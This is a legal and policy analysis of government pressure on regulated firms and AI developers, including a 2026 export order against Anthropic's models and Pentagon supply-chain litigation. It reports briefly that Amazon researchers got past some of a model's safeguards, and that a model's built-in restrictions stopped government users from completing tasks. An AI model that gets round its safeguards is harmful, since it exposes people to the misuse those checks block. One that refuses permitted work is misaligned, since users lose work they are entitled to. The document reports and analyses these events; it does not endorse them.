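A regulator can also use its power over licensed companies to hurt a person or group it does not license. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator under a Democratic governor, of doing this in 2018.

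Vullo's department was investigating insurance that the NRA endorsed for its members. The investigation had a sound legal basis, because some of the policies covered intentional criminal acts, which New York law does not allow. After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's. The NRA alleged that she described technical violations that were common across the industry and said she would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, especially the NRA. She later issued guidance urging insurers and banks to consider the reputational risks of dealing with the NRA. Lloyd's and two other firms paid fines totalling more than $13 million and agreed not to provide NRA-endorsed insurance in New York, even legal policies.

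In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA's lawsuit against Maria Vullo, a former New York financial regulator, proceed. Justice Sotomayor wrote that an official may criticize a group and urge others to avoid it, but may not coerce a regulated company into punishing it for its views. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has authority over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. Coercion was not excused by the fact that insurance policies the NRA endorsed were illegal. At this early stage, the Court had to assume the NRA's allegations were true, and nobody had proved what Vullo said at her meeting with Lloyd's, the insurance market.

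The ruling is useful to AI developers because they depend on cloud providers, banks and insurers that officials regulate. It protects supporters of both political parties equally, and the liberal American Civil Liberties Union represented the NRA. But in 2025, after the NRA had spent seven years in court, a federal appeals court held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful.

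### Tariff exemptions

Fotak, Lee, Megginson and Salas, in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, looked for favouritism in thousands of decisions about one kind of permission, the tariff exemption, much as Mehta and colleagues did with merger reviews. During his first term, President Trump imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, and American importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative to exempt particular products.

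The study compares the outcomes of 7,015 applications linked to publicly traded companies with each company's earlier political donations. Officials approved 1,022 of the applications, or about 15%. A one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Republicans was associated with a rise of about 3.9 percentage points in the chance of approval, while the same increase in donations to Democrats was associated with a fall of about 3.4 points. These differences are large relative to the 15% base rate, since a company one standard deviation above average in giving to Republicans would have had roughly a 19% chance of approval, compared with about 11% for a company one standard deviation above average in giving to Democrats.

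The most informative finding is that Republican donors did well while Democratic donors did badly. Large companies with good lawyers donate more and probably also write better applications, which could explain the first result but can't easily explain the second.

The study is observational, however, and companies that support different parties may differ in what they import and how badly a tariff hurts them. Statistical controls can only partly account for these differences. The study also cannot show that officials looked up anyone's donations, because companies close to the administration may have received better advice about what to write. It covers one programme under one president, so it does not show how Democratic officials would have used the same power.

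The way officials ran the programme would have made favouritism hard to detect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2021 that the trade office had not fully documented its procedures for deciding requests. The trade office had denied 87% of roughly 53,000 requests, most often because the applicant had not shown severe economic harm. Because the standard was vague and most requests were denied, an official could favour a company by applying the standard a little less strictly, and a rejected company could hardly show that it had been treated unusually.

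### The June 2026 export order

Export control law normally restricts what companies send abroad, such as advanced chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two AI models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards against such use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. In a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable and approved its release.

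On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

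Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the power in the 2018 Act.

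The order was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies, and that it doesn't publish them or invite comment before sending them. This letter was broader than the earlier ones.

Lutnick cited the legal risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no facts to support it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness in Fable's safeguards.

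Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to the models. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because export law can treat releasing technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and leaving the models running would have risked criminal penalties. It therefore switched them off for everyone, including Americans.

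Lutnick lifted the order in two steps. On June 26 he allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos without a licence, which restored access for around 100 organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access to Mythos (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026), but Fable stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew the whole order on June 30, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable returned on July 1.

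As conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to provide computing capacity for government research.

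These conditions concern security, unlike the investment plan HPE offered antitrust officials, but they cover much more than the reported weakness. Anthropic now has to keep satisfying the official who shut down its product, including about models it hasn't built yet, and no statute defines the standard it has to meet. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick describing the talks as work to "analyze and approve" Fable. Export law gives Commerce no general power to approve AI models for sale to Americans.

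### Was the order lawful?

The main legal difficulty is that using an AI model over the internet may not be an export. A user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The House of Representatives also passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

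The military-intelligence rule cited for the order also fitted it badly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that the rule concerns particular users in particular countries, yet Lutnick restricted foreigners everywhere, including in allied countries. The essay suggests Commerce could argue that access might amount to a transfer of technology, because foreign laboratories can question a model many times and train their own on the replies. It considers this argument unpersuasive because, under Commerce's own rules, merely potential access to technology is not a release of it.

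Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic. He thought the authority was at least plausible on its face, because some of a model's answers could count as controlled information about cyberattacks. The justification for blocking all foreign access depended on how well Fable's safeguards worked, which the two sides disputed.

No court settled the question while the order was in force. Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American firm with Canadian developers, sued on June 23 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted. Such a lawsuit is also harder than an ordinary challenge to an agency, because the 2018 Act exempts most export control decisions from the usual statute on judicial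 review. A challenger generally has to argue that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution, not just that they weighed the evidence badly.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick for the missing reasons in a letter with 12 questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what facts the order was based on, whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard, what would persuade it to lift the restrictions, and who would decide. Before releasing a model, a developer should be able to answer most of these questions by reading the law.

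### The security case and its critics

The government had good reason to worry about these models. Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards. If the safeguards failed, foreign hackers might have gained a powerful tool. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who said that the company's own warnings supplied the legal basis for acting against it and that the company had treated them as branding.

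Officials also had earlier grievances about security. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) draws on a Washington Post report that Anthropic had told the government about 111 organisations due to receive an earlier version of Mythos, and later added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut the company off when asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

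David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly imposed export controls after he refused. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything. Almost all of this comes from people with a stake in the dispute, many of them unnamed, describing private phone calls.

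The technical evidence made public so far favours Anthropic. The company reported that less capable public models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert to whom it showed the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Anthropic later tightened Fable's safeguards, which now also block harmless programming requests more often.

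Some critics objected to the tool more than to the decision. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where a government can track physical goods, which it cannot do with software. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might tell the government less about future models. That would be a serious problem, since the government learned of the weakness only because a company volunteered the information.

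Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. In its June 12 statement, it asked for an open and fair process, set out in statute and based on technical evidence. Days before the order, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, provided the law also guarded against political favouritism. OpenAI also wanted a regular process, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The two companies' support deserves some scepticism, because an established developer can afford a licensing process that might keep a start-up out. Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking that advantage.

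### Haste and political motive

Haste and bias can produce the same bad order, but they call for different remedies. A deadline for giving reasons would have helped if officials acted too fast, but if they wanted to punish Anthropic, they could have written some reasons and gone ahead anyway.

There is plenty of evidence that officials acted in haste. They gave 90 minutes' notice by telephone and cited a rule about specific countries to justify a worldwide ban. They locked out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. They apparently had no plan for a company that couldn't tell its American users from foreigners. None of these mistakes would have helped an official who wanted to hurt Anthropic and then win in court.

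The evidence of a political motive is more mixed. Sacks had called Anthropic "woke", and the administration was already fighting the company over the Pentagon's use of its models. Kelley reported that a judge found unlawful retaliation in that dispute in August, but a divided appeals panel later sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. But he did not issue the order, and his reaction doesn't establish who was behind it. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes.

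Officials sent no such letter about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although Anthropic said that model could find the same flaws. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government. If that threshold is real, it explains the difference in treatment without politics. But officials had not published it, so nobody outside the government could check whether they were applying it evenly.

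On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. This is some evidence against the theory that the government cared only about Anthropic. The government was gentler with OpenAI, which got a request before release, while Anthropic got an order three days after releasing its model. The earlier crisis may explain that difference, since by the time of OpenAI's request, both sides knew what a refusal could lead to. OpenAI's case is also less open to review, because the company agreed to a request and so had no order to challenge. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, could only remark that the process wasn't optimal.

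This evidence clearly shows that officials acted hastily, but a political motive is plausible and unproven. Officials had a genuine concern, a warning from a credible source and an existing distrust of the company. They might have given a friendlier developer a few more days. Such unequal treatment would be misuse, but the public record can't show it. This assessment would change if officials were found to have ignored an equally serious weakness they knew about in a comparable model, or if messages linked the order to the Pentagon dispute.

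Even without knowing the motive, a developer watching these events knows that officials can remove a product within hours and restore it after private talks. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House."

### Three proposals in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three main bills on the most capable AI models, but none had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely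 mainly on transparency, audits and incident reports.

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. This would put the new power in the same department that issued the June order. The regulator may have better experts and clearer rules than Lutnick had, but it would answer to a secretary whom the president can fire. Unless a bill separates the regulator from that chain of command, a president could use it to punish a developer.

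The FRONTIER Act (2026), whose text the Office of Rep. Trahan published in July, defines catastrophic risk partly in numbers. It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving biological weapons. People could still disagree in good faith about whether a risk is foreseeable, but an official would struggle to apply this definition to a developer's political opinions. The definition is much narrower than the "public interest, convenience, and necessity" standard. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer would have less guidance on how to keep its risk low enough.

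An approval law needs a more demanding standard than an emergency power, which requires officials to identify a danger. Under an approval law, officials have to decide how much evidence of safety is enough for every release, and they could always ask for one more test. How well the MONITOR Act resists misuse therefore depends heavily on whether developers can know the required tests in advance, as *Certified Safe* proposes. The SAFE AI draft's limits on capability growth are less risky if officials set one limit for the whole industry instead of a different one for each company.

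Under general administrative law, a company can ask a court to overturn a final agency decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the statute, unless Congress says otherwise, as it did for export controls. Keeping ordinary review for an AI regulator would be an improvement, because a judge could consider whether the evidence supported the decision. But a right of appeal protects developers less when the law requires approval before release, because a refused model stays off the market during the lawsuit and courts are slow to intervene when an agency hasn't decided. A developer that doesn't need permission to release its model can keep selling it until officials act, and can then ask a judge to suspend their order.

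| Proposal | When officials can stop a model | Main strength on the test | Main weakness on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Before every covered release, by withholding approval | Every developer of advanced models faces the same requirement | Delay harms a developer even without a refusal |
| SAFE AI Act draft | By blocking a model or limiting the growth of capabilities | Injured third parties can sue a developer that officials favour | Evaluators inside the company give officials constant leverage |
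| FRONTIER Act | By using an emergency power | Developers don't need permission for ordinary releases | A loosely drafted emergency could repeat the June order |

The FRONTIER Act does best on the test because its ordinary duties don't give officials control over release dates. Those duties also apply to a class of developers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version covered anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the danger comes from the emergency power. That danger would be smaller if officials had to state the threat in writing, treat comparable models alike and go to court within days to keep an order in force.

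The MONITOR Act is the most exposed to political misuse, but it may also offer the most protection against a disaster. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, an emergency order after its release may come too late. A legislator who considers that likely can reasonably accept more risk of misuse for the added protection. Universal approval would also make favouritism easier to detect than selective letters like the one Anthropic received, because the agency would handle many comparable applications. If it had to publish how long each one took and which conditions it imposed, researchers could look for favouritism as Fotak and colleagues did with tariffs. But AI releases would be much rarer than tariff requests, so only a large bias would show up in the statistics.

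The SAFE AI draft is harder to classify. Liability to third parties reduces favouritism, because an injured person can sue a developer whatever officials think of it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff called for "truly independent" monitors inside companies and a legal duty on every company to accept them. Independence matters because an evaluator who works in a developer's offices could learn about its lobbying plans or its dealings with journalists as well as its safety failures. Monitors might also alert a regulator to a real danger early enough for it to ask for a small correction, making an emergency order less likely.

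A federal law can also reduce states' power to act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft, reported in September, that would have let the federal government block unsafe models while overriding state AI laws. If a federal regulator then spared a friendly developer, the states would have had less authority to step in. The three later bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

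Federal ownership of AI developers would create another conflict of interest. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, report that President Trump was exploring ways to give the public a financial stake in leading AI companies, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own half of the largest ones. They object that competitors would wonder whether officials were protecting the government's investment. Under an approval law, a government that owned part of one developer could raise the value of its shares by delaying a competitor's model.

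None of these powers will work well if the regulator can't assess models itself. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* warned that evaluation methods, ways to measure loss of control and certified assessors did not yet exist, and would take years to develop. An approval agency that opened before they were ready would probably have a queue, and its officials would have to choose whose model to examine first.

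## The Pentagon's action against Anthropic under two statutes

The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer and had no licence to withhold from the company, so it used two procurement laws that let it exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth invoked both on March 3, 2026. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that his action under one law was illegal, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld his action under the other. The two cases involved the same company, the same dispute and much of the same evidence, so comparing them is the closest available thing to a controlled test of how a law's design affects its use against a critic.

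### The contract terms and the deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what followed, and its account is mostly undisputed. The Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for this work, allowing military users to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack a target by itself.

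In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace every restriction with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI could enable kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. Amodei kept exchanging drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, but also published a long essay calling for strict limits on AI surveillance and weapons. Newspapers began to cover the dispute.

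Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but objected that no supplier should hold a veto over the military, and he said that the department's other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

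At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline passed, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and ordered his department to designate it a supply-chain risk. He added that no business working with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as answering customers' emails.

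Other agencies obeyed within hours or days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, State Department staff were told to cancel "everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the Treasury ended all use. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, found that no agency had documented a supply-chain concern about Anthropic in the years before the president's post.

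On March 2, Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying the designation. Hegseth signed the formal determinations the next day, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

### The two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because, as Lawfare explained, one of the two laws sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit. Congress wrote the laws eight years apart, and their wording differs slightly.

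| | Section 3252 of title 10 (2010) | Section 4713 of title 41 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What officials can protect | The Pentagon's national security systems | An agency's information technology, including contractors' work for the agency |
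| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none | Officials must hear the supplier first, unless the need is urgent |
| Finding on milder measures | Required in writing, with an explanation to Congress | Required in writing |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on August 27 | Lost 2–1 on September 25 |

The text of section 4713 gives suppliers better procedural protection before they are excluded. But Hegseth relied on the exception for urgent cases, so Anthropic could respond only after the exclusion had taken effect. Anthropic pointed out to the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon also expected it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That suggests the Pentagon could have taken a week to hear from Anthropic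 before excluding it.

### The San Francisco judgment

Lin blocked all the measures temporarily on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27.

She found retaliation under much the same three-part test as in the Media Matters case, covering protected speech, deterrence and cause. On cause, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's response. Even then, the government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without that motive.

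The government argued that a company negotiating a contract is only doing business, not engaging in protected speech. Lin answered that limits on military AI are a matter of public concern even when the person discussing them has a contract at stake. She relied partly on the Supreme Court's *Vullo* decision.

The government did not dispute the second part. More than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they had doubts about doing business with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cut its defence-related revenue by at least half and cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

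To assess the motive, Lin looked at timing and at what officials had written. Hegseth had condemned the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" the day after Amodei's public refusal. Michael's memo was even more damaging because it was the official justification for the designation, and officials who retaliate seldom include the target's press statements in their formal reasons. He wrote that Anthropic's risk level had "escalated" during the negotiations, partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

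The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this for two reasons. The restrictions had been in place for two years without alarming anyone, and the government's lawyers now said they feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed, which implied that accepting the terms would not have prevented the designation. The second reason is weak. Hegseth's ultimatum on February 24 allowed Anthropic to avoid the designation by signing, and the lawyers' argument months later is poor evidence of what he would have done if Amodei had agreed.

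Courts give the government more freedom to restrict the speech of its employees and contractors than the speech of other people. Lin held that this leniency did not apply, because banning a company's private business with others goes well beyond managing a contract. She added that the government would have lost anyway, since a ban across all agencies had little to do with protecting military systems.

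Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process. The designation damaged the company's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, so officials had to give it notice and a chance to respond beforehand unless there was an emergency. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company.

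A hearing would probably have exposed a factual mistake. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic's executives said under oath that the company cannot see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before use. The government offered no contrary evidence and stopped pressing the point. It argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. But the Pentagon decides whether to install future versions, so it had plenty of time to hold a hearing first.

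Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert attacks. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and put them in its contracts. Lin reasoned that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking difficult questions or holding out for particular terms.

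Hegseth had also skipped some of the law's checks. He declared that no milder measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. His six identical letters to congressional committees left out the explanation that Congress requires. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

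The designation was also "arbitrary and capricious", the standard phrase for an agency decision without a genuine, reasoned basis. Michael wrote his justification one business day after Hegseth had announced the designation, and the reasons later changed in court. On March 17 Michael swore that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about updates. The morning after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." By April officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model for cybersecurity. Lin concluded that people who really feared sabotage would not have behaved this way.

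Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. Under her ruling, the Pentagon doesn't have to use Claude, can end its contracts by lawful means and can choose whichever supplier it likes. The ruling blocks the three measures she found unlawful: the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation.

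### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The exclusion under section 4713 stayed in force throughout this period. On April 8, a panel of three D.C. Circuit judges declined to suspend it but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of military AI during a war.

The same panel ruled for the Pentagon on September 25 in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude presented a risk the statute covers. They concluded that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would perform as needed, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and a disagreement had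 arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current overseas operation.

Section 4713 covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product's design so as to deny or disrupt its use, and much depends on how "manipulate" and "deny" are read. In ordinary English, to manipulate a thing can mean to control or adjust it. In that sense, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks has manipulated its design, and each refusal denies the user a function. "Manipulate" can also mean to tamper dishonestly, and the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously" suggest this narrower meaning. The majority's reasons fit the broader meaning, because Anthropic openly admitted the restrictions that the majority relied on. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for settling key parts of the case with a dictionary when the legislative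 history points to a different kind of threat.

Under the broader meaning, the law covers nearly every AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making biological weapons. Officials could therefore target almost any of them. The trade association CCIA similarly warned of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Officials must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that milder measures won't do, but these requirements constrain them only to the extent that courts are willing to check those findings.

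At the appeals court's hearing in May, Katsas and Rao questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth's judgment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In September they held that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. Judges have reason to be cautious here, because they know less than the Pentagon about what a military system must do in combat. Lin accepted that too, but she checked whether officials had behaved as if they believed their own assessment, which takes no military expertise.

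Katsas and Rao also rejected the constitutional claims. They found no due process violation because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then let the company respond. This reasoning is in tension with the Hesai decision unless the Pentagon faced a real emergency.

On retaliation, the majority agreed with Lin about the first two parts of the test but disagreed about the cause. In the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. Officials acted only when he refused the contract term. The judges wrote that Hegseth's insults did not change this because his post was mainly about that refusal,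 and that "the nub of this dispute was contractual".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether it was retaliation.

### Why the courts disagreed

The wording of the laws explains part of the split. Section 3252 refers to "an adversary", a term that is hard to apply to an American company with a top-secret clearance, while the broader law refers to "any person", which certainly includes Anthropic. If Hegseth had used only section 3252, the Pentagon would have had a much weaker case before any judge. Wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because Henderson thought even the broader law didn't apply to Anthropic, and the First Amendment is the same in both courts.

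The evidence before the two courts differed less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit also had statements from Anthropic's executives, and the courts seem to have described the same incidents in different terms. Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had blocked government users. Lin explained that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas also wrote of a dispute over a military operation. Lin found that one unnamed executive had asked a software vendor about it, that nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop the use of Claude, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection.

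The route of review affected both the scope of each case and how the courts described the burden of proof. Lin could consider everything the government had done to Anthropic, including the ban on contractors' private business with the company, which government lawyers admitted had no legal basis. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower decision about the Pentagon's own supply chain, and a narrow measure looks less like revenge. The difference in the burden of proof can decide a case when officials have mixed motives. In Lin's court, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove it would have acted anyway. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion.

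Four judges are far too few to separate the influence of politics, an obvious suspicion, from their honest views about deference. President Biden appointed Lin. Ars Technica's *Trump-appointed judges refuse to block Trump blacklisting of Anthropic AI tech* (2026) noted that Trump appointed Katsas and Rao and that both had worked in his first administration. But Henderson, also a Republican appointee, sided with Anthropic.

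The comparison is less controlled than it first appears, because the law, the court, the burden of proof and the measures under review all differed. Hegseth invoked both laws, and his action under one of them survived. The comparison still shows that an official who chooses between overlapping statutes also chooses the definition of the offence and the judges who will review the action.

The disagreement about motive depends on what changed in early 2026. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic's advocacy could not be the cause, because the Pentagon had tolerated it for two years. Lin reasoned the same way about the restrictions. Both arguments are flawed because Hegseth's insistence on "any lawful use" and the public quarrel about it began together that winter, so the timing cannot show which one led the Pentagon to act. The ideal comparison would be a supplier that refused the same term without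 commenting publicly, but on Hegseth's account no other supplier had objected.

The new contract term is probably enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic. It doesn't explain why the president barred the company from agencies with no military role, or why Hegseth tried to cut it off from private customers. The evidence of retaliation is therefore strong for those broad orders and weaker for the exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems. If so, both courts may have been roughly right about the most important measures before them, although Michael's complaint about the press is hard to explain except as a reaction to speech.

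### A buyer's right to refuse

The government's best argument is that any buyer may turn down a supplier it doesn't trust, and that an army has more reason than most to do so. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. It argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to voters. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, a requirement no commander could plan around.

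This argument is stronger for AI because nobody can test a large model on every situation it will encounter, and a supplier with strong moral views might train them into a model more deeply than the Pentagon could tell from the contract. The Pentagon could reasonably prefer a supplier that shares its idea of what the product is for.

But this is a reason not to buy Claude, and nobody in either case disputed the government's right to refuse. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could stop buying it. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, observed that the Pentagon had chosen a rarely used security statute over ordinary procurement channels. The choice mattered because a company that loses a contract loses one customer, while an official finding that it endangers national security alarms its other customers too. Lin noted in her March preliminary injunction ruling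 that the government had never before applied the label to a domestic company.

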